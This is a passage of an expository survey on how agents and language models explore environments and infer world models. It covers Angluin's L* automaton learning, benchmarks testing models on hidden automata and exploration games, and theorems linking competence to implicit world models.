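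The office robot needed memory because many corridors looked alike, and even a simple box can require it. Suppose the lamp comes on at the second press of b. It is off both before and after the first press, but the next press turns it on only in the second case. Lehmann and colleagues make the same argument about game screens. They call two histories distinguishable if some sequence of actions, allowed after both, would lead to different observations, costs or outcomes. If an agent's model assigned the same internal state to both histories, it would predict the same future for both and be wrong about at least one, so it needs two states even when the screens are identical. In their example, a scrolling view shows the same picture at two places in a level, but pressing "right" produces a different next picture in each. Their system therefore tracks the state through every action instead of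 inferring it from the latest picture alone.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The lamp box is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and an alphabet of input letters. For each state and letter, a fixed rule gives the next state. Some states are accepting (in the lamp box, those with the lamp on). A word is a finite sequence of letters, and the DFA accepts a word if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. The set of accepted words is the DFA's language.

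Two words belong to the same class if, whatever letters are added to the end of both, the language contains both of the extended words or neither. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) uses as its starting point, states that a DFA exists for a language exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest DFA has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states, so a learner has one specific automaton to find.

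In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a learner that can ask a teacher two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the hidden DFA accepts a given word. With the lamp box, this means resetting the box, pressing the buttons in order and looking at the lamp.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete DFA. The teacher either confirms that it has the right language or returns a counterexample, which is a word that one of the two DFAs accepts and the other rejects.

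Angluin's algorithm, L*, records the answers in a table. Each row is a word that leads to some state, and each column is an ending to try from there. If two rows differ, their words must lead to different states. *Learning Automata* (2024), a teaching note based on Angluin's paper, gives the two checks L* makes before it proposes a DFA. The table must be closed, meaning every state reached by one more letter matches a state already on the list. It must also be consistent, meaning two words with matching rows still match after adding the same letter to both.

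For the original lamp box, where one press of b is enough, L* works as follows:

1. It starts with the empty word ε as its only state and its only column. The lamp is off, so the entry is 0.
2. It asks about a and b. The answer for a is 0, which matches ε. The answer for b is 1, which matches nothing, so the table is not closed and L* adds b as a second state.
3. It asks about ba and bb. Both answers are 1, so both words lead back to the state reached by b.
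4. The table is now closed and consistent. L* proposes a DFA with two states, in which a leaves the first state unchanged, b leads to the second, and neither letter leaves the second.
5. The teacher confirms that the DFA is correct.

| Word | Accepted | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | First state |
| a | 0 | Returns to the first state |
| b | 1 | Second state |
| ba | 1 | Stays in the second state |
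| bb | 1 | Stays in the second state |

This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. If the lamp instead needs two presses of b, the answers for ε, a and b are all 0, so L* proposes a one-state DFA that never turns the lamp on. The teacher might return the counterexample bb. L* then adds b and bb to its list of states. The rows for ε and b now match, but appending b to each gives different answers (0 for b and 1 for bb). L* repairs this inconsistency by adding b as a column, which separates ε from b. After answers on 11 words in total, it proposes the correct three-state DFA.

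Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state, so it needs at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest DFA has states. Its total running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample (*Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic*, 2025). If the learner instead receives a fixed list of labelled words, finding the smallest DFA that fits them is NP-complete. Choosing the observations can therefore make learning easier, even though it makes planning harder.

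### Why counterexamples matter

Suppose a box has the same two buttons, but its lamp comes on only after one secret sequence of 20 presses. A DFA for this box needs just 22 states, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. As with the combination lock, a learner limited to membership queries has to try them one at a time, which takes about 524,000 queries on average even if it knows the length. A learner that can also make equivalence queries can find the sequence with one, by proposing a box whose lamp never comes on, because the only possible counterexample is the secret sequence.

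An equivalence query is powerful because it tests a claim about infinitely many words at once. But Angluin proved in 1990 that no learner using only equivalence queries can identify every DFA in polynomial time. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) also studies other queries, such as whether the proposed language is a subset of the hidden one.

Ordinary environments have no teacher, but an agent can test its hypothesis on random sequences instead. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least 1% of them would pass 300 independent tests less than 5% of the time. Random tests are unlikely to catch errors that appear only on rare sequences, so a hypothesis that omits the secret code would almost certainly pass.

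### Exploring without resets or a fixed goal

Membership queries also require the agent to restart the environment before each question, which an agent inside a house usually cannot do. Rivest and Schapire removed this requirement in their 1993 paper *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, which treats the learner as a robot in an unfamiliar deterministic environment. A homing sequence is a series of actions after which the robot's observations determine which state it has reached. In a row of four rooms, walking west three times always ends in the westernmost room. In other environments, the final state depends on the starting state, but the robot can identify the final state from its observations along the way.

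The robot begins with a guess at a homing sequence. It runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of observations that the sequence produces, and treats the state reached after that pattern as that copy's start state. If the same pattern sometimes leads to different states, the answers within one copy will eventually conflict, and the robot lengthens the sequence. Rivest and Schapire proved that this method succeeds with high probability in polynomial time, although the robot still needs a teacher to supply occasional counterexamples.

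The method assumes that the robot can return to every state. The lamp box violates this assumption because the lamp, once lit, can never go out. If an agent presses b first and has no reset, it can never learn what a does while the lamp is off.

Many environments also involve chance, so the agent must estimate probabilities. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. The agent first explores without any reward, in episodes of H steps each. It then receives a reward function and must use only the data it has collected to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. For an environment with S states and A actions, the paper gives an algorithm that needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of H and logarithmic factors. It also proves that every algorithm needs at least about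 S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case.

Doubling the number of states therefore roughly quadruples the amount of exploration needed. When the agent knows the reward in advance, the exploration needed grows only in proportion to S, because the agent only has to estimate how good its choices are for that reward. To prepare for any reward, it needs good estimates of the S²A transition probabilities. Its model may still be incomplete, because the algorithm can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach. The bounds assume that the agent always sees the current state, so they do not apply to the identical screens described above.

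### Language models on hidden automata

L* provides an unusually clear standard for testing language models because it shows that the task is solvable and how many queries it takes. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to test models on hidden DFAs over a two-letter alphabet. Each model had one tool for membership queries and one for equivalence queries, and had to propose the correct DFA before its queries ran out.

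They tested six models on 80 randomly generated DFAs, with 20 in each of four size bands: 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 states. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they ran L* and TTT, a 2014 algorithm that handles long counterexamples better than L*. The query budget for each DFA was at most twice the number used by the better of these two algorithms.

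The teacher picked each counterexample at random from those at most three letters longer than the shortest one, because a shortest counterexample would reveal that the proposed DFA and the hidden one agree on every shorter word. The harness kept all past queries and answers in the model's context but discarded its reasoning after each step. The model could output only a tool call, so it could not write down an observation table or run a program.

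Both classical algorithms identified every DFA, while all six models did worse as the number of states grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the DFAs with 4–5 states, and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some steps, identified 15%. The three models without reasoning identified none with four or more states. No model identified more than five of the 20 DFAs (25%) with 8–9 states.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall success rate rose from 0% when the query budget equalled the better algorithm's query count to 55% when the budget was twice that. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only modestly with the extra queries.

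On the smallest DFAs, models that succeeded often used about as many queries as TTT. On average, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used 2.5 fewer, Llama used the same number, and GPT-5.4 used 2.64 more. On DFAs with 8–9 states, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 45.8% more queries than TTT on average when it succeeded. That average comes from at most five runs, and the budget kept it from exceeding 100%.

Menaged and colleagues list the queries that four learners made for the language of the lamp box, words containing at least one b:

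| Learner | Membership queries | Equivalence queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L* | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| TTT | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Gemini proposed a DFA that accepts nothing, then one that accepts everything, and guessed the rule from the two counterexamples. This works well when the likely rules are few and simple. Llama wasted a membership query on aa. It had already received aa as a counterexample to its first proposal, which showed that the hidden DFA rejects aa.

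Gemini continued to rely on guesses when the DFAs were larger. L* adds a state only when the answers prove that it is needed, so each DFA it proposes is larger than the last, and it never makes more equivalence queries than the hidden DFA has states. Gemini exceeded that limit in 92.5% of all its runs, and in every run it at some point proposed a DFA that was no larger than an earlier one. No model reproduced the query sequence of either algorithm, which is evidence that they were not repeating a memorised procedure.

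To find out why runs failed, Menaged and colleagues took the answers each model had collected and ran three programs on them that infer a DFA from a fixed set of labelled words. The researchers counted a run as a planning failure if none of the programs found the hidden DFA, because the model had probably not asked the right questions, and as a reasoning failure if at least one did. Every model had both kinds of failure, but planning failures made up most of the failures among the weaker models and a smaller share among the stronger ones. The division is approximate because the programs use heuristics, so they may miss a DFA that the answers determine, or find the right one when other DFAs fit equally well.

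The models also made worse use of their evidence as it accumulated. A query counted as non-informative if it repeated an earlier one or proposed a DFA that contradicted an earlier answer. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of the queries from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, were non-informative, compared with 0% for the classical algorithms. This measure somewhat overstates the waste, because a DFA that contradicts an earlier answer can still return a new word as its counterexample. But it does show that models proposed DFAs without checking them against answers in their own context.

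A harness can do that checking. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to infer regular expressions, a compact notation for the languages that DFAs recognise. A program compared each proposal with the hidden expression and returned counterexamples. Before submitting a proposal, the harness tested it against every counterexample so far and sent failures back to the model for repair. It also grouped similar counterexamples into patterns, such as S[0-9]#run for all strings with a single digit between S and #run, and showed the model its earlier explanation so that it could find the mistake.

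Compared with ordinary prompting without counterexamples, success on the hardest groups of tasks in two collections rose from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%. The gain comes from both better evidence and better use of it. It doesn't show that models can choose informative questions, because the teacher selected all the counterexamples.

The automata results are already dated, because all six models predate GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. Lehmann and colleagues report near-maximum scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using those two newer models. Menaged's team also left out GPT-5.4 with reasoning because of its cost, although a trial on one DFA from each size band showed no sign of a large difference. Single runs in the study took up to about 20 hours and cost up to about $50. The setup probably matters as much as the model's age, since an agent that could write and run code might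 implement L*.

### What competence implies about a world model

An agent might also succeed in an environment without writing down a model of it. The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, bounds the error in the model implied by a broadly competent agent's choices.

Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem covers agents whose probability of success, on every goal up to depth n, is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. From such an agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

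|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a push opens a stuck door with probability 0.7, and the door shuts afterwards. The agent must push it ten times, and can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. It declares its choice through its first action. Nothing it does can change the odds, so it should choose the likelier outcome. When k is 6, "at most k" has a probability of 0.35, so the agent should choose "more than k". When k is 7, "at most k" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent should switch. An observer who sees only these first actions can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten.

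If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.7 is at most about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, which is five times the probability itself. The agent may therefore have no information about a trapdoor that opens once in a thousand steps. The same paper proves that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step, because such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, without estimating how likely it is to work.

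The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the full state. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovery procedure also worked on agents that violated the performance condition by failing completely at some goals. The procedure's average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

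Cifuentes relaxes the assumption of full observation in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provided that δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent must know the relevant probability to place the right bet, but after that it can act at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. For an agent exploring a house, success at goals it can check is therefore weaker evidence that it has a model of what it can't see.

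### Accurate prediction without a coherent model

Other researchers have found models that predict very well but lack a coherent world model. The main early work, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, tests sequence models against a known DFA. Under its strict definition of recovery, a model can almost always predict the next move correctly and still be far from recovering the DFA.

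One example is a game on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A move is valid if the chosen column has space. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states.

They therefore use two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, for two sequences that lead to different states, the model identifies the continuations that are possible from only one of those states. They apply these tests to transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained from scratch on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with altered street lengths,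 or random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

In the last column, a random valid turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time without these random turns, but it rarely recovered from detours. The same study tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, the strongest of them at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction.

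In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which depends on the same masses and distances as the orbits. The formulas that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

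Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead tend to treat different positions as the same if they allow the same next moves. When a model trained on game transcripts had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Grouping positions this way is enough to predict one move, but two positions with the same legal moves now can have different ones later, like the two states of the lamp box in which the lamp is off.

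These findings are compatible with the theorem because the models do not meet its conditions. The theorem requires competence at many goals of several steps each, whereas the transformers had learned to predict the next item in a sequence. The taxi models could reach destinations along familiar kinds of routes, but the two trained on shortest paths failed after detours, so they were not competent from every state. The theorem also takes the states as given and concerns whether an agent's choices reveal the transitions between them, whereas Vafa and colleagues test whether a model has learned which histories lead to the same state.

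The model trained on random walks comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its training data included many situations that efficient routes avoid. When random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices, it still produced valid routes 74% of the time. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it also treated two routes to the same place as leading to different states.

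## Search and deduction games with a limited number of questions

Many tests of exploration use games that are much simpler than a hidden automaton. The agent gets a fixed number of questions, and the experimenter can calculate or estimate how well a good player would do with them. This makes it easier to tell whether an agent asked poor questions, stopped too soon or used the answers poorly.

Early studies of exploration by language models, including Krishnamurthy and colleagues' *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), often used multi-armed bandits. In a bandit, as in the two-button machine described earlier, the player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payouts and tries to earn as much as possible. A player that sticks with one option may have explored too little, or it may have good reason to prefer a payout it knows. Newer designs avoid this ambiguity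 by scoring only the best result the agent finds or its final answer.

### Traps for an agent that settles early

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three games in which an easy early success leads the agent away from the best solution. The score is the best value the agent finds divided by the best value available. A bad query therefore doesn't lower the score, but it uses up one of the agent's limited queries.

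- **HillSearch:** The agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10, and each query reveals the height at one point. The main version has seven low hills, with peaks of up to 5, and one narrow peak of height 20. An agent that never leaves the low hills scores about 0.25 at most.
- **TreeSearch:** The agent sees the layout of a tree with 772 nodes and uncovers their values one at a time, always next to a node it has already uncovered. Three of the six main branches are traps. A trap branch starts at 2 and a good branch at 1, but values in a trap soon level off and end at 16, while values on a good path rise by 4 at each step and end at 45.
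- **MaxSatSearch:** The agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions its setting satisfies. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular switches to be right at once. The other 40 don't involve those four switches, so an agent that satisfies only these scores 0.33.

The trap in TreeSearch is easy to spot, because by the second node of a branch a good path is at 5 and a trap only at 3. An agent could check two nodes in each of the six branches and follow a good path to its end in 22 queries, and the smallest budget in the study was 36. MaxSatSearch is more like the silent combination lock, because changing one of the four key switches has no effect unless the other three are already right. But random guessing works fairly well. Each random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four switches right, so at least one of 24 random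 settings will succeed with probability 0.79.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program of a few lines for each game. In HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. In TreeSearch, it picks the next node at random, favouring nodes whose parents have high values. In MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half the budget, then flips single switches in the best one. These programs are rules of thumb, so an optimal player could do better.

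The models were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. With 48 queries, their average scores on one version of each game were:

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
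| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple programs beat every model on every game. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5 mini scored lower with it on all three games. The study tested the full-size GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so it does not show how well that model would play with more.

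Extra queries often helped little. When the HillSearch budget rose from 36 to 48 queries, Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.30 to 0.33, and GPT-5 went from 0.85 to 0.72. The standard error is about 0.05, so GPT-5's drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the extra queries helped.

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B used its query budget. In one failed HillSearch run, it spread its first six queries across the range and used the other 42 near low peaks. In TreeSearch, once it entered a path, it usually followed that path to the end. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time, and in some runs it kept submitting the same setting after finding a high score. These behaviors explain the low scores of one small model, but GPT-5 may have failed in other ways.

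The comparison favours the programs somewhat, since the people who wrote them knew where the traps were. But the HillSearch program didn't depend on careful tuning. It outscored all the models when it used anywhere from half to all of its budget for exploration, and it outscored Qwen2.5-7B when it used only 10%. On 50 randomly generated versions of each game, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42, while the programs averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77.

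### Restarts and summaries

The researchers then divided the 48 queries among two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. In theory, this can't improve on the best single-run strategy, because a model could ask the same questions in one run and use all the answers together. In practice, it usually helped. With four runs of 12 queries, Qwen2.5-7B's TreeSearch score rose from 0.71 to 0.96 and GPT-5's from 0.63 to 0.94. Gains were less consistent elsewhere. GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score rose from 0.78 to 0.82 with two runs but fell to 0.76 with four.

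TreeSearch shows why restarts can work so well. A good path has exactly 12 nodes, including the first node of the branch, so a model that picks a branch at random and follows it to the end needs 12 queries to reach the maximum. It has a 50% chance of picking a good branch in one run and a 94% chance of picking at least one over four runs. With a total budget of 36, each of the four runs gets only nine queries, which is enough to reach a value of 33 on a good path. With the budget split this way, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71, the same as in a single run. Restarting makes the model leave a branch after a fixed number of queries without teaching it when to leave, which works if that number suits the game.

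Splitting the budget tends to help when success is rare. If a model succeeds in 30% of full-length runs and 21% of half-length runs, at least one of two half-length runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.79² = 0.38, compared with 0.30 for one full-length run. If the success rates are 90% and 64%, the probability for two half-length runs is 0.87, so one full-length run is better.

In another experiment, the harness periodically deleted Qwen2.5-7B's history and replaced it with a summary. With the best summary frequency for each game, the model's scores rose from 0.33 to 0.62 in HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 in TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new observations, but they included some analysis that the model would otherwise have had to do itself. In HillSearch, for example, the summary listed the unexplored gaps and included a question about whether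 the previous agent had become stuck on a local peak. The experiment shows that a harness can reduce early commitment, but not that the model would have noticed the gaps by itself.

### Choosing evidence and using it

A low score in these games can come from bad queries, bad conclusions or both. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two separately with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer counts.

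If the player presses a button once and sees red, the probability that it is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%. If the player sees green, the probability falls to 6.25%. The best strategy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. This gives the right answer in 67.8% of games. Returning to a favourite leads to failure in HillSearch, but it is correct here because a green result would greatly reduce the probability that the button is biased.

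To separate skill at choosing presses from skill at using the evidence, the researchers kept each player's presses but used Bayes' rule to choose the final answer. The difference between the resulting score and the best strategy's score measures how much the player lost through poor presses. The rest of the player's shortfall comes from poor use of the evidence. Forty-six people averaged about 61% correct, similar to GPT-5 mini, one of the best models.

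Extended reasoning mainly helped models draw conclusions from evidence. Across eight models, it reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor presses by 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions. But every model chose presses less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 model settings.

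GPT-5 shows both effects. Without extended reasoning, it pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, and the button it named after 15 rounds had on average a 52% probability of being the biased one. Extended reasoning raised this figure to 80%. It also raised the probability that the button GPT-5 chose to press was the biased one, from about 25% to 61%.

Older models had trouble with both skills in AR-Bench, a set of question games that Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*. The clearest case is a game in which the player must find a secret number made of four different digits. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 5,040 possible numbers, and the best strategies never need more than seven guesses. OpenAI's GPT-4o had 25 rounds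 but found the number in only 35% of games.

With so many spare guesses, a player can make many that are merely reasonable and still win, as long as it keeps track of what the answers rule out. GPT-4o often failed to do this. In 61% of its failed games it misunderstood the feedback, and in 55% it didn't finish working out where a correct digit belonged (some games had both errors). When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had 100 rounds instead of 25, its success rate rose from 8% to only 18%.

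Two other games in AR-Bench depend more on what the player asks. In one, a detective questions five suspects about a murder. In the other, the player asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event. Models often asked suspects vague questions, such as whether they had noticed anything unusual, or asked about facts already in the puzzle. To measure progress, Zhou and colleagues prepared key questions about each case and checked how many could be answered from the conversation so far. This share rose by an average of 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o's conversations contained the answers to 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the puzzles.

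The researchers also gave several models the same finished transcripts to interpret. Larger models generally drew better conclusions, especially in the puzzles, so better questioning alone would not have closed the gap between models. The suspect and puzzle games are less exact than the number game because another language model supplied the answers and nobody knows the best possible line of questioning.

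### Learning from one trial to the next

Models do much better when the hidden rule is simple. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) tested them in a game called Feature World. The agent picks up objects of various colours and shapes and receives a reward if an object has the right feature, such as being blue. If a blue cube earns no reward, the best next choice is an object with a different colour and shape, because it tests two new features at once.

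The score is the share of games in which the agent finds a rewarding object within the most steps an optimal player could need. Over 200 games per condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or nearly matched the optimal player. But random picks also do well in the easiest versions. With three colours and three shapes, an optimal player needs at most three steps, and random picks succeed within three steps about 70% of the time.

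A harder version rewards only a combination of two features, such as a blue cube. Most models did much worse on it, and their scores fell further as the number of colours grew. GPT-4o did no better than random picking when there were more than seven colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, stayed close to optimal throughout.

Sawyer and colleagues then used a text version of the game Alchemy. The agent dips stones into potions that change their size, colour or shape, and scores points by placing valuable stones in a cauldron. Hidden rules determine the value of each stone, from −3 to 15, and the effect of each potion. These rules stay the same for ten trials, but the supply of stones and potions changes with each trial. An agent that learns the rules through early experiments should therefore score more in later trials.

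Without help, none of the four models improved significantly over the ten trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well from the first trial, which left it less room to improve. Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini beat a simple program that dips stones at random and remembers nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not beat it by a significant margin. The researchers then asked each model to write a summary after every trial and showed it that summary in place of the full record. Average scores rose for all four models, and all except o4-mini now improved significantly from the first trial to the last five.

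Each condition had only ten episodes, so small differences between models are uncertain. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the summaries both prompted the models to draw conclusions and shortened the text they had to read. But the models, unlike Qwen2.5-7B in *Failing to Explore*, wrote these summaries themselves and drew their own conclusions, some of which were wrong.

One published example shows how a summary can preserve an error. In the first trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro dipped a small purple stone in a pink potion and nothing happened. It noted that pink appeared to have no effect and recorded which stone it had tested. By the fifth trial, its summary had extended this result to all stones, stating without qualification that pink has no effect. Yet the same summary recorded that turquoise turns small purple stones into large ones, and in Alchemy pink reverses turquoise,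 so pink should shrink a large purple stone.

The researchers also changed the hidden rules after ten trials without telling the models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had summaries and some background on the game, their scores dropped at first and then recovered fully. Without this help, both models' scores collapsed after the change. GPT-4o, given the same help, learned the original rules well but did no better than the random program after the change. This suggests that learning rules and noticing that they have changed are different skills, and that a test with fixed rules measures only the ability to learn them.

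A prompt can also make a model test its assumptions before it acts on them. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, had models run small experiments before planning each task. In one type of task, a robot arm always stops a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 80% of these tasks within 100 steps with the experiments, and at most 6% with four other planning methods. GPT-4o improved less, completing 22% with the experiments and at most 12% with the other methods. In a paint-mixing task with wrongly labelled tubes, neither model succeeded more than 36% of the time, even with the experiments.

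### Open-ended search in Little Alchemy 2

Unlike the games so far, in which the agent looks for one rule or one best value, Little Alchemy 2 (unrelated to Alchemy) has no single answer. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 of them. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so combining elements at random soon becomes inefficient.

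*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares how many elements models and people discovered in 500 attempts, using records from 29,493 human players. People discovered 42 on average. GPT-4o found 35, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and Llama 3.1 8B found 9. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 177, while DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average.

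A player may choose an element because they have rarely used it before, or because it is likely to lead to many further discoveries, a property the researchers call empowerment. The element "human", for example, leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. People and o1 took empowerment into account, while GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly chose elements they had used less often. Making the models' choices more random led to fewer repeated combinations, but most of the new ones failed. Advice about strategy raised GPT-4o's average only to 43, an increase that was not statistically significant.

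The title's claim that models "think too fast" is based on measurements inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 layers. Signals related to the model's choice and to how rarely it had used an element were strongest in layers 1 and 2, while the signal for empowerment peaked at layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model settles on a choice before it takes empowerment into account. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a signal in an early layer can predict the choice even if the model has not yet decided. When the researchers switched off the early signal, the model made mostly invalid moves, so the test could not show how that signal affects exploration.

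The gap between o1 and the other models is large, but better exploration may not explain all of it. Players have published the game's recipes online, and a model that remembers some of them can find elements without searching. The invented rules in Alchemy and the random numbers in AR-Bench make such recall much less useful.

### Games without a space to map

These text games don't test whether an agent can find its way around a building, because none of them requires it to build a map from different viewpoints. In HillSearch, the agent can jump across the whole range as easily as it can take a small step, and in TreeSearch it has the full layout from the start. The games also report results in words or numbers, so the agent can't misperceive an object or lose track of which way it is facing.

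In a small test that added perception, Sawyer and colleagues built a 3D version of Feature World. Gemini 1.5 Pro watched video of a factory room and told a human player which object to place on a conveyor belt, and a light showed whether the object was correct. The model chose objects much more efficiently than a random player and was close to the optimal player. But in 8 of its 15 games it misidentified or overlooked an object or misread a result. It was significantly better at naming the correct feature from its own games than from the random player's only when the researchers excluded games with vision errors. The human player did all the moving, and the model never had to work out where anything was.

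## Rooms explored compared with rooms shown

Most tests of whether a model can combine views into a map use the passive setting, where the model doesn't decide where to look. In VSI-Bench (2025), models answer questions about videos recorded by someone walking through indoor scenes, and in MindCube (2025), they reason about a space from a few still views.

*Theory of Space* (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much that decision matters by asking the same models questions about the same rooms, once after they had explored the rooms themselves and once after they had read a scripted explorer's log.

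### The rooms, the actions and the questions

The main scenes have three connected rooms, each six squares by six, with four objects per room. Each of the 12 objects occupies one square and faces north, south, east or west. The agent starts at a random position. It can go to any object it sees, turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, look at the 90-degree field in front of it, or stop. It can also ask for an object's exact coordinates, but this counts twice as much as a look, and the models rarely did it. Exploration lasts at most 20 steps.

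Each room has two versions, one in an image world and one in a text world. In the image world, each look returns a picture from a 3D simulator, and the prompt includes reference pictures that show what various distances look like and which side of each object is its front. In the text world, each look returns a description such as "chair is front-left and near". "Near" means up to two squares away, "mid" means two to four, and "slightly far" means four to eight. The agent doesn't need to recognise anything in the text world, but the descriptions are coarse, so it may need several looks to locate one object precisely.

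The first five of the nine question types in the table concern routes through the rooms, and the other four require something more like a view from above.

| Question type | What the model must work out |
|---|---|
| Direction | The compass direction and distance from one object to another |
| Perspective taking | Where one object appears to a viewer at another object, facing the way that object faces |
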